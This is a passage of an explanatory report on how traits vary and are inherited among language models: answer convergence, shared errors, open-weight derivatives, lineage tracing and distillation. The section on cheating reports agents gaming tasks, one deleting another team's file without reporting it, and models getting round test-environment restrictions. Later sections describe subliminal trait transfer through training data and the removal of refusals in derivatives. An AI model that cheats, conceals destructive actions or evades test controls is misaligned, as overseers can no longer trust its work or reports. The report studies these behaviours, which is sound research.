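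If eight of ten answers are "river", one is "thief" and one is "weaver", the terms are 0.8 × ln 0.8 = −0.179 and, twice, 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.230. The entropy is 0.639, so the effective number of ideas is exp(0.639), or 1.9. The three ideas provide about as much variety as two equally common ones. Five rivers and five weavers give an effective number of exactly 2, almost the same, although the two sets of answers are quite different. The share of the most common idea, 80% in the first set and 50% in the second, is therefore worth reporting too.

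Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 recent models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number was 1.86. When they included answers that offered the user a menu of metaphors, the effective number rose to 6.23. Only five of the models wrote these menus. So most of the apparent variety in ideas came from format, which is a real trait but not the one the researchers meant to measure.

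Time was also a favourable example for the original claim. Its most common idea accounted for 68% of answers in a labelled sample, the second-highest share among twelve topics. The most common idea about nature accounted for 23%.

The more important objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference, but nearly all of those pairs answer different requests. They now describe the reference as only a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same request will share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified.

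Against this baseline, an average similarity of 0.71 between two companies' models is not a sign of convergence. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the first figures suggested. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of responses from the same model had a similarity above 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas.

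### How people compare

Schaeffer and colleagues could not say whether people's answers would vary more than the models' answers. They tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so human answers might repeat that metaphor too.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing collection of answers from volunteers. They compared these with answers from 23 open-weight models to the same 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Answers from different models therefore varied more than answers from a single model, but less than answers from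 different people. Basque was the exception, as people's answers were more alike than the models'.

Parikh had human figures for 20 of the one-word categories, from a study of American undergraduates around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their responses, and the students' made up 36%. For trees, the figures were 95% and 31%. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and Parikh counted only the first. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The gap remained when each model had a single vote, to match the one answer per student. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

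So the convergence is real, at least for short answers and favourite ideas. But a pool of answers contains two kinds of variety, and selection among models can use only one of them directly. Schaeffer and colleagues measure variety as one minus the average similarity. For their 15 models, it splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{0.341}_{\text{all answers}} = \underbrace{0.191}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{0.150}_{\text{between models}}$$

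More than half of the variety, 56%, would still be there if everyone used a single model and asked it repeatedly. If some models then had more successors than others, this would change the mixture of ideas only through the remaining 44%. (How much a model's answers vary is also a trait, on which selection could act separately.)

### Shared mistakes

People often use one model to check another's work, which helps less if both make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is approximate.

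Another test, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), has a noise floor built in. It covers 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities. Two attempts by the same model had errors that correlated at 0.906, and attempts by two different models at 0.591. If all the models' errors vary by about the same amount, these two numbers split the variance into three parts:

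- 59% is common to the models, because certain questions lead them all astray in the same direction.
- 32% (0.906 − 0.591) is particular to a model and recurs when it tries again.
- 9% is noise, which changes from one attempt to the next.

Because models share much of their error, averaging estimates from several models improves accuracy very little. The average of N estimates whose errors correlate at r is only as precise as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or 1.65, independent estimates. Selection depends on the errors specific to each model, which successors could inherit. These account for a third of the variance, which is not negligible.

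It is less clear whether a developer's models share such mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice tests when both are wrong. Models with the same developer or base agreed more often, as did more accurate models. But *Shared Item-Level Error* reports that models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike. The two studies used different tasks and models, which may fully explain their different results.

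### Traits on which models differ widely

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and each version of a scenario runs five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

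| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

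With five runs in each of 25 scenarios, each model had at least 125 runs. If the runs are independent, chance should typically shift a rate of 8% by no more than about 2.4 points, and a rate of 63% by no more than about 4.3. The 0.3-point difference between OpenAI's two models could easily be noise, but the 55-point difference between two Google models is too large for chance to explain.

These same models give similar answers about oaks. In Parikh's census, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.35 bits and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.20, with overlapping margins of error. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about fifteen times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

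The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in tests of hacking skill, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute attributes the differences between models largely to training technique. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking other systems or searching the internet, whereas Claude models got around the restrictions of the test environment.

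However, the size of these differences depends on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and it cut the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A ranking under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another. Plant breeders have the same problem with varieties that do well in one field and badly in another, so they grow all the varieties together in several fields. Researchers could likewise test every model under the same few sets of instructions and treat a difference as a stable trait only if it persists across them.

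Models also differ in how well they resist attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, such attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Style can differ sharply too. For example, one turn of phrase opened most of Claude's honest answers but few of Kimi's.

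Models may differ little in their values, as with the one-word answers. Parikh cites a dashboard by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on which models made to choose between alternatives ranked them almost identically. This could be consistent with the cheating results, since two models could agree that honesty matters and still differ in how often they cheat when a task is hard.

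### Splitting the variation between developers

When customers switch companies, the market can select only on differences between companies, whereas a company choosing which of its own models to build on can select on differences among those models. Replacing every model's score with its developer's average shows how much of each kind of variation exists. The variance that remains is between developers, and the variance this removes is within them.

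Take the seven models in the table from companies with more than one entry. They average 14.2%. The OpenAI models average 0.95%, the Anthropic models 4.1% and the Google models 29.8%. Adding up the squared distances from the overall average gives:

- Total: 2,975
- Between developers: 1,285, or 43%
- Within developers: 1,690, or 57%, nearly all of it from Google

Sorting n models into k groups at random would still account for (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average, which here is 2/6, or 33%. So 43% is not much evidence that the developer matters. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, the share between developers rises to 75%, compared with 40% by chance. Seven models are clearly too few to settle the question. Better evidence is that, as Faisal reports, OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates among all 20 models that Gray Swan tested. The developer probably matters for cheating,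 but it is a poor guide to how any one model will behave.

The census has enough models for a firmer answer. Parikh's scores cover 58 models in the main lines of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI (the maker of Grok), Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) and DeepSeek. For these, 25% of the variance lies between companies, compared with 9% by chance. Nearly all of that comes from DeepSeek. Without it, the share is 7%, and random sorting would give 8%. For the other five companies, then, knowing who made a model says essentially nothing about how conventional its answers are. (Some of the spread within companies is change over time, since four of the six lines became more conventional from release to release.)

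Two companies' models can be equally unconventional on average but in different ways, so averages can miss similarities among models from the same developer. Parikh therefore checked which rare answers models have in common. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match came from the same developer, compared with about 43 expected from how often and how far each model strays from the common answers. Developers therefore slightly influence which rare answers their models give.

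Selection among current models therefore has plenty of variation to act on in cheating and resistance to misuse, and some in style and in the mistakes particular to each model. There is little variation in favourite answers and common ideas, and probably little in stated values. Much of the variation in cheating is within a single company's range of models, so Google could change its average rate of cheating a great deal just by choosing which of its own models to build on, even if it gained and lost no customers.

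## Open-weight derivatives: inheritance by copying and modifying weights

Selection can act on differences between models only if successors inherit them. The clearest case of heredity is a derivative of an open-weight model, because it starts as an exact copy of its parent and loses only the traits that later modification changes.

Under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a model is a derivative if it starts from another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other model's architecture or code. Wu (2026), in the Chinese news report *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, writes that the American company Thinking Machines largely followed the architecture of DeepSeek V3 for its open model Inkling and began post-training with text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models. Inkling is not a derivative of DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2.5 because it did not start from the weights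 of either. Tenet, a legal model from the American company Harvey, is a derivative of Kimi K3 because it started from that model's weights.

### Four ways to modify a model

Full fine-tuning can change every one of the parent's weights.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights frozen and adds a small set of new numbers. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a table of weights W by adding the product of two much thinner tables:

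$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent exactly.

Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It involves no new training and is meant to keep the parent's behaviour. Quantized models rarely have descendants. In the IBM family that Laufer and colleagues mapped, thirteen of the base model's eighteen children were quantized versions, and none of those thirteen had children.

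Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. It is the only one of the four methods that gives a model several parents, and Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than the others.

### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

For each model in their study, Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata, which are tags for things like licence, task and language. They also collected the model cards, free-text descriptions that about two thirds of the models have. They treated this text as the model's DNA and scored the similarity of two models from 0 to 1 by the terms they shared, with rarer terms counting for more. They then compared relatives in fine-tuning families with models paired at random.

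Related models were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like their parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite result. Suppose that every child of a parent shifts by the same amount d in some trait, and that each child also changes at random, independently of its siblings, with variance v. The average squared differences are then

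$$\text{parent and child: } d^2 + v \qquad\qquad \text{two siblings: } 2v$$

If all change is random, d is zero, and the squared difference between siblings is twice that between parent and child. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if d² is larger than v, meaning the shared change outweighs the individual changes. For example, if a parent supports 20 languages and its two children support one and three, the children differ from each other by 2 and from their parent by 19 and 17.

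Laufer and colleagues found shared directions of this kind in several traits. One was the licence, which changed in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded parent-child pairs. The ordering of the twenty most common licences that best fitted these changes accounted for 84% of them. If changes were equally common in both directions, no ordering would account for much more than half. Licences usually changed from a restrictive one, such as that for Google's Gemma models, to a permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

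The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering, from basic language tasks, such as filling in a missing word, through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning. Child models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, most often keeping English, and their model cards were about half as long.

Even modest rates of change accumulate over generations. Some lines of descent on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations long. If the licence had a 15% chance of changing at each generation, only 44% of lines would still have the original licence after five generations.

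The result about siblings may be partly an artefact. A fine-tuned model's metadata includes a tag that names its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. About 30% of derivatives have model cards that mention automatic generation, and siblings made with the same software would also share its standard wording. Neither problem affects the licence and task figures.

A more serious limitation is that the study measured descriptions of models, not their behaviour. A developer can change a licence tag without altering the weights, or train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without updating any tags. The study therefore provides good evidence that people label derivatives in predictable ways, but almost none about whether flattery or honesty is heritable.

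Weights can show the reverse pattern. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, fine-tuned an image model three times, changing only the random seed. The siblings' weights were further from each other than from their parent's, as expected from random mutation. So models may learn the same thing through quite different changes to their weights. Distance between weights is useful for establishing descent, but it is a poor guide to whether two models behave alike.

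### Which behaviours survive fine-tuning

Tenet, for example, kept much of the ability of its parent, Kimi K3. Harvey made Tenet by training Kimi K3 for about two months in roughly 1,750 simulated legal workplaces. According to company figures reported by Wu, Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as Kimi K3 and about 20% more contract tasks, while largely keeping its parent's general legal knowledge. These figures cover only the law, so a decline in another subject, such as chemistry, would not show up in them.

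Models also largely keep refusing harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. *SafeGene* (2026) reports tests on models from five families, each fine-tuned for four tasks unrelated to safety. On average, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 32.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 39.9% afterwards.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with adapters and similar lightweight methods could weaken a model's safety, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. The result depended much more on the method and the base model than on the training settings.

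Some developers deliberately remove their model's refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes several such models in its sample of public derivatives, along with models trained on harmful data. Averages from ordinary fine-tuning are a poor guide to these models.

Even for ordinary fine-tuning, an average loss doesn't measure heredity. Suppose two parents resist 90% and 50% of attacks, and after the same fine-tuning their children resist 80% and 48%. The average has fallen from 70% to 64%, a change that the Price equation would count as a difference between parents and offspring. But most of the difference between the two lines remains. The transmission ratio, which is the difference between the offspring divided by the difference between their parents, is

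$$\frac{80 - 48}{90 - 50} = 0.8$$

If both children had resisted 64% of attacks, the average would have fallen by the same amount, but the ratio would be zero, and selection among the parents would have had no effect on the next generation's safety. *SafeGene*'s two averages are compatible with either case. Telling the two cases apart requires giving all the children the same fine-tuning and comparing each with its own parent.

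A model's preferences can change even when nobody intends it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how strongly models favour particular animals while being fine-tuned on data designed to carry no such preference. Some preferences rose, others fell, and a few rose briefly before returning towards their starting point. Stronger preferences fluctuated more (the correlation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another), but the fluctuations were small. A preference that started 10 percentage points stronger typically fluctuated by only 0.7 points more in the first setting and 0.1 in the second.

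The shift in a model's preferences under neutral training is much closer to random mutation than the licence changes are. It also provides a noise floor for studies of inheritance, since a developer's training data has clearly changed a preference only if the preference moved further than neutral training would have moved it.

Fine-tuned models also inherit traces of the exact texts their parent models were trained on. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built small families of language models by fine-tuning each generation on a new task. They measured how much probability the models assigned to examples from an ancestor's task. In 22 of 24 cases, the descendant still assigned more probability to the ancestor's training examples than the original base model did. For new examples of the same task, this was true in only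 11 of 24 cases, about what chance would produce, so there was no sign that the descendants had also kept a general improvement at the task.

Derivatives can also inherit weaknesses from their base model. Tan and colleagues (2025), cited by Ogawa and colleagues, found that attacks designed against a base model work better on its derivatives than attacks designed against an unrelated model.

### Tracing undocumented descent

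Estimating a model's heritability requires knowing which models are its parents, which often nobody has recorded. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage. Uploaders supply the information that does exist, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) still treats their declarations as the most reliable evidence for checking other methods.

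Horwitz and colleagues' method works from the weights alone. It measures the distance between two models u and v as the average distance between their corresponding layers:

$$d(u,v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert u_l - v_l \rVert$$

where L is the number of layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between them.

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one is the parent. To work that out, the method uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights are far more extreme than the rest. Kurtosis generally rises while a model learns broad skills in its initial training and falls during specialised fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned relatives, the model with the highest kurtosis is therefore probably the oldest.

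Suppose models X, Y and Z have kurtosis scores of 9, 7 and 6. The distance is 1 between X and Y, 1 between Y and Z, and 2 between X and Z. The short distances link X to Y and Y to Z. X has the highest score, so it is the ancestor, which makes Y its child and Z its grandchild. For larger families, an algorithm finds the tree that best fits all the distances and directions of descent.

The method found 94% of parent–child links in a collection of 105 fully fine-tuned image models, and all the links in a similar collection made with adapters of varying rank. It found 79% in a deeper family of 121 models. Quantizing half the models reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

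These results depend on the assumptions that each model has a single parent, that the investigator knows whether it comes from broad training or specialised fine-tuning, and that all the weights are available. In the tests, the investigators also knew how many separate families there were. Merged models have more than one parent, and the weights of closed models are not available, so neither kind meets all of these assumptions.

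Ogawa and colleagues' method, from November 2026, doesn't need the weights. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts, which some commercial services provide. For each task, the method measures how much better model m predicts the examples than a possible parent f does. It then scores the pair as

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\left(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\right)$$

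where δ₍₁₎ is the largest improvement on any task, δ₍₂₎ the second largest and δ_min the lowest value, which is negative if m predicts some task worse than f. The true parent should have a high score, because its child has trained on exactly one further task.

For example, suppose developers train a base model on mathematics, then train the resulting mathematics model on translation to produce a translation model. The mathematics model differs from the translation model by 0.5 on translation and 0 on everything else, so its score as the parent is 0.5. The base model differs from the translation model by 0.6 on mathematics and 0.5 on translation, so its score is only 0.1.

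Across 25 families of seven or nine models, this method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the investigators had the training examples, and 56% when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a family of seven. When Ogawa and colleagues compared distances between weights instead, they recovered every link, but not its direction. Their method assumes that the investigator knows the original base model and all the tasks, and that no model is missing or was made by merging others. Few families on Hugging Face meet all these conditions.

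Errors in the family tree make traits look less heritable than they are. If 26% of the recorded parents were unrelated models, a true heritability of 0.8 would appear as about 0.59. The actual underestimate would probably be smaller, because a wrongly recorded parent is often another relative.

### A few ancestors with many descendants

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen in August 2026, 2.6 times the total for Meta and 4.7 times the number based specifically on Meta's Llama. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

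The number of models derived from the Qwen family depends heavily on how they are counted. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put it at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026).

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count, which covers only derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models and excludes repackaged copies for local use and models with five downloads or fewer. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) describes a South Korean study that found a smaller lead for Qwen. Of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, 46.8%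 were based on Qwen, 14.7% on Gemma and 13.8% on Llama.

People don't necessarily build on the models they use most. In January 2026, DeepSeek and Xiaomi models led open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with 31% and 27% of the text processed by the leading open models there. Qwen's fitness is therefore very high if we count derivatives as its descendants, but much lower if we count running copies.

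If developers build on few families, the differences between families contribute less to the variation among derivatives. Suppose the families' values for some trait are independent draws with variance V, and family k supplies a share p of the derivatives. The expected variance due to differences between families is then

$$V\left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen derivatives come from the same family. Ten equally popular families would preserve 90% of V. Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives, Meta for 11% and Google for about 10%, so the sum is about 0.5 and about half of V remains. If Qwen's share reached 90%, less than a fifth would remain.

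This calculation leaves out variation within families, which may be large. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, and developers modify them for many purposes. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced another generation on December 4, 2026. Two derivatives can therefore both count as Qwen but have different parent models.

The dominant family has also changed quickly. In January 2024, 58% of new derivatives were built on European models, chiefly those of the French company Mistral. Meta led later that year, and then Qwen overtook it. Each change of leader can make a new family's distinctive traits common, whether or not those traits helped it succeed. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, attributes Qwen's growth to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and permissive licences. If that is right, a tendency to flatter could spread with Qwen's weights even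 though no developer chose Qwen for it.

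## Which traits pass from teacher to student through distillation

A distilled student gets none of its teacher's weights, unlike a derivative, which starts with all of its parent's. The student can inherit traits only through the text the teacher writes or the probabilities behind that text. Some traits pass even when nobody could find them by reading the training data, and some obvious traits of the teacher don't pass at all.

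### What the student learns from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, partly at random.

In the commonest form of distillation, the student sees only the tokens that the teacher picked. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \ln p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

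where x is the question, y with subscript t is the teacher's t-th token, and p_S is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is low if the student would probably have written the same answer.

The other main form shows the student the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens it could have picked:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

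Here v runs over all possible tokens and p_T is the teacher's probability. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a teacher that has to name a tree gives oak a probability of 90%, maple 9% and willow 1%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. If the teacher picks oak, the loss on text is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Training makes oak likelier, but the student gets no information about how the teacher ranks maple and willow. The loss on probabilities is

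$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.09 \ln\frac{0.09}{0.3} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.1} = 0.23$$

and reducing it corrects all three figures at once. With unlimited samples both forms would lead to the same probabilities, but the teacher names a willow only about once in a hundred answers. The choice of form therefore matters most for things the teacher rarely does.

In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies the probability that it would have written each token, so the student learns without seeing any of the teacher's writing. The loss is the average of ln(p_S/p_T), summed over the tokens, where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to each token.

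### Distillation as a heredity experiment

Researchers can measure a transmission ratio for distillation by having two teachers that differ in one trait answer the same questions. They then train two identical copies of a student, one on each teacher's answers. The ratio is the difference in the trait between the trained students divided by the difference between the teachers.

Testing whether a trait passes from teacher to student requires comparing the student with one trained by a teacher without the trait, as well as with itself before training. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, measured how often models protected people from a risk of harm when doing so would cost a business something. IBM's small model Granite did so in 24.1% of scenarios before training. This rose to 44.7% after training on answers from an unmodified teacher, but only to 28.1% after training on answers from a version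 of that teacher that readily accepted such risks. Distillation itself had made Granite more careful, and the risk-accepting teacher had cancelled most of the gain.

### Subliminal learning

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a teacher model a standing instruction to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numbers and trained a student model on the rest. They trained a control student on numbers that the same teacher model wrote without the instruction.

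When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student, the share of the student's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. Preferences for other animals and some harmful tendencies passed in the same way, and they also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models.

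They also proved a theorem that explains why the base model matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change Δ turns the original model into the teacher. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. In the simplest case, training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Comparing this direction with the teacher's own gives

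$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So whatever the training questions are about, the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, and moves it towards the teacher whenever the teacher's outputs on those questions have changed at all.

A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Let its answer to a question about numbers be a + b, and its fondness for owls be a. The owl-loving teacher has a = 0.1 and b = 0, so its numerical answer is 0.1. Training the student to give that answer raises both weights to 0.05, because both affect the answer equally. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for owls, although it was trained only on a number. In a model from another family, fondness for owls might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at zero.

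The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs. Real distillation takes thousands of steps, usually on sampled text, so whether a trait passes to the student still has to be tested.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested subliminal learning in three open-weight models. They scored each number sequence by how much more likely the owl instruction made it. The average score of a teacher's own sequences can't be negative, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A single sequence's score was only weakly correlated with its immediate effect on the student (0.27 at most). But when the researchers sorted sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group, the correlation after 200 steps was about 0.8. The trait seems to pass through many small effects in the same direction, so deleting a few suspicious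 examples is unlikely to stop it.

They then paired every teacher with every student. Each student trained on the 10,000 of the teacher's 40,000 sequences in which the student's own probabilities showed the strongest trace of the instruction. The figures are the percentages of answers that named the owl.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
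| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Untrained Qwen and Llama named the owl about 1% of the time, so they picked up almost nothing from other families. (The results also vary a great deal between runs. In the main experiment, which did not select sequences in this way, Qwen students of a Qwen teacher averaged 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points.)

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment and added actors, politicians and chess moves. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. When the Qwen teacher's instruction was to love Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

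Transfer was stronger for politicians than for animals, and stronger through numbers than through chess moves. Qwen students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A parent model with a strong trait can therefore have offspring with less of it than average, and a study that reported only the owl results would not show this.

A teacher can sometimes pass traits to a student built on a different base model, too. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as another model, removed all identity names from its output, and trained a Gemma student on what remained. They tried five identities, and each time the student came to rank the teacher's assigned identity first. Preferences for animals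 and plants passed between the two families more weakly, though more training data strengthened them too. A model's name for itself may therefore pass unusually easily, which would make it a poor guide to what else the model inherited.

### Dispositions carried by correct answers

Number sequences are unusual training data. Tang and Yen instead used correct, step-by-step answers to science and mathematics questions, which are ordinary distillation data.

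The two teachers were copies of Qwen3-32B trained on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The first teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the second learned to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead. After training, the first teacher avoided harm in 56.3% of test scenarios and the second in 24.9%. Their general ability and their readiness to refuse harmful requests did not change significantly.

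Both teachers then answered the same questions. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so neither teacher's students had better answers to learn from. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral 8B and Granite 4.1 8B, none of which shares the teachers' base model.

In one test, two Granite students had to decide whether a delivery company should adopt routes that were twice as fast but carried a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. They listed much the same advantages and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe ones.

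Across all the scenarios, the two Qwen students avoided harm 58.7% and 31.0% of the time. The transmission ratio is therefore

$$\frac{58.7 - 31.0}{56.3 - 24.9} = \frac{27.7}{31.4} = 0.88$$

The Granite students differed by 23.5 points, which gives 0.75, and the Ministral students by 15.2, which gives 0.48. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. When Tang and Yen repeated the Qwen and Granite experiments with two more random seeds, the average difference was 23.2 points for Qwen and 19.6 for Granite, so 0.74 and 0.62 are better estimates.

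A ratio like this is meaningful only if the teachers and students took the same test in the same way. All of them took ManagerBench, a set of scenarios about conflicts between safety and business goals. In the main tests, the models reasoned before answering. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35% of scenarios when it reasoned first and in 17% when it answered directly. If the teachers had answered directly and the students had reasoned, the ratio would have reflected the difference in instructions as well as inheritance.

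#### Where the signal is

At about 2% of the positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Most of these tokens are ordinary words or punctuation, such as "how" or "the", and none of the most common ones is related to safety. Tang and Yen trained new students that did not learn from those positions. The differences between students fell to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite, giving ratios of 0.62 and 0.30. Leaving out the same number of other positions gave ratios of 0.86 and 0.83.

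The result is clear for Granite, because 9.5 points is well below the 16.7 to 23.5 range of the three ordinary runs. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because its ordinary runs ranged from 18.7 to 27.7. Some of the difference remained for both models, so the disposition does not depend on those tokens alone.

Paraphrasing did not remove it either. When another model rewrote all the answers before training, the Granite students still differed by between 7.3 and 22.2 points, depending on which model did the rewriting. The rewriter also influenced the student. Compared with the untrained Qwen student, the student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers scored 14.5 points lower on harm avoidance when Ministral had rewritten them, but 18.6 points higher when Granite had. A model that cleans or rephrases the training data should therefore count as another parent in a family tree.

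The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation, in which the students never saw the teachers' text. The differences were smaller, at 7.4 points for Qwen (a ratio of 0.24) and 9.1 for Granite (0.29). This isn't enough to conclude that text is the stronger channel, because the training settings differed and Tang and Yen had not tuned them for this method.

#### Weaker results from another teacher

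Tang and Yen repeated the main experiment with two teachers made from Mistral Small 3.2. The two differed by 26.8 points. The ratios come from single runs.

| Student | Qwen teachers | Mistral teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
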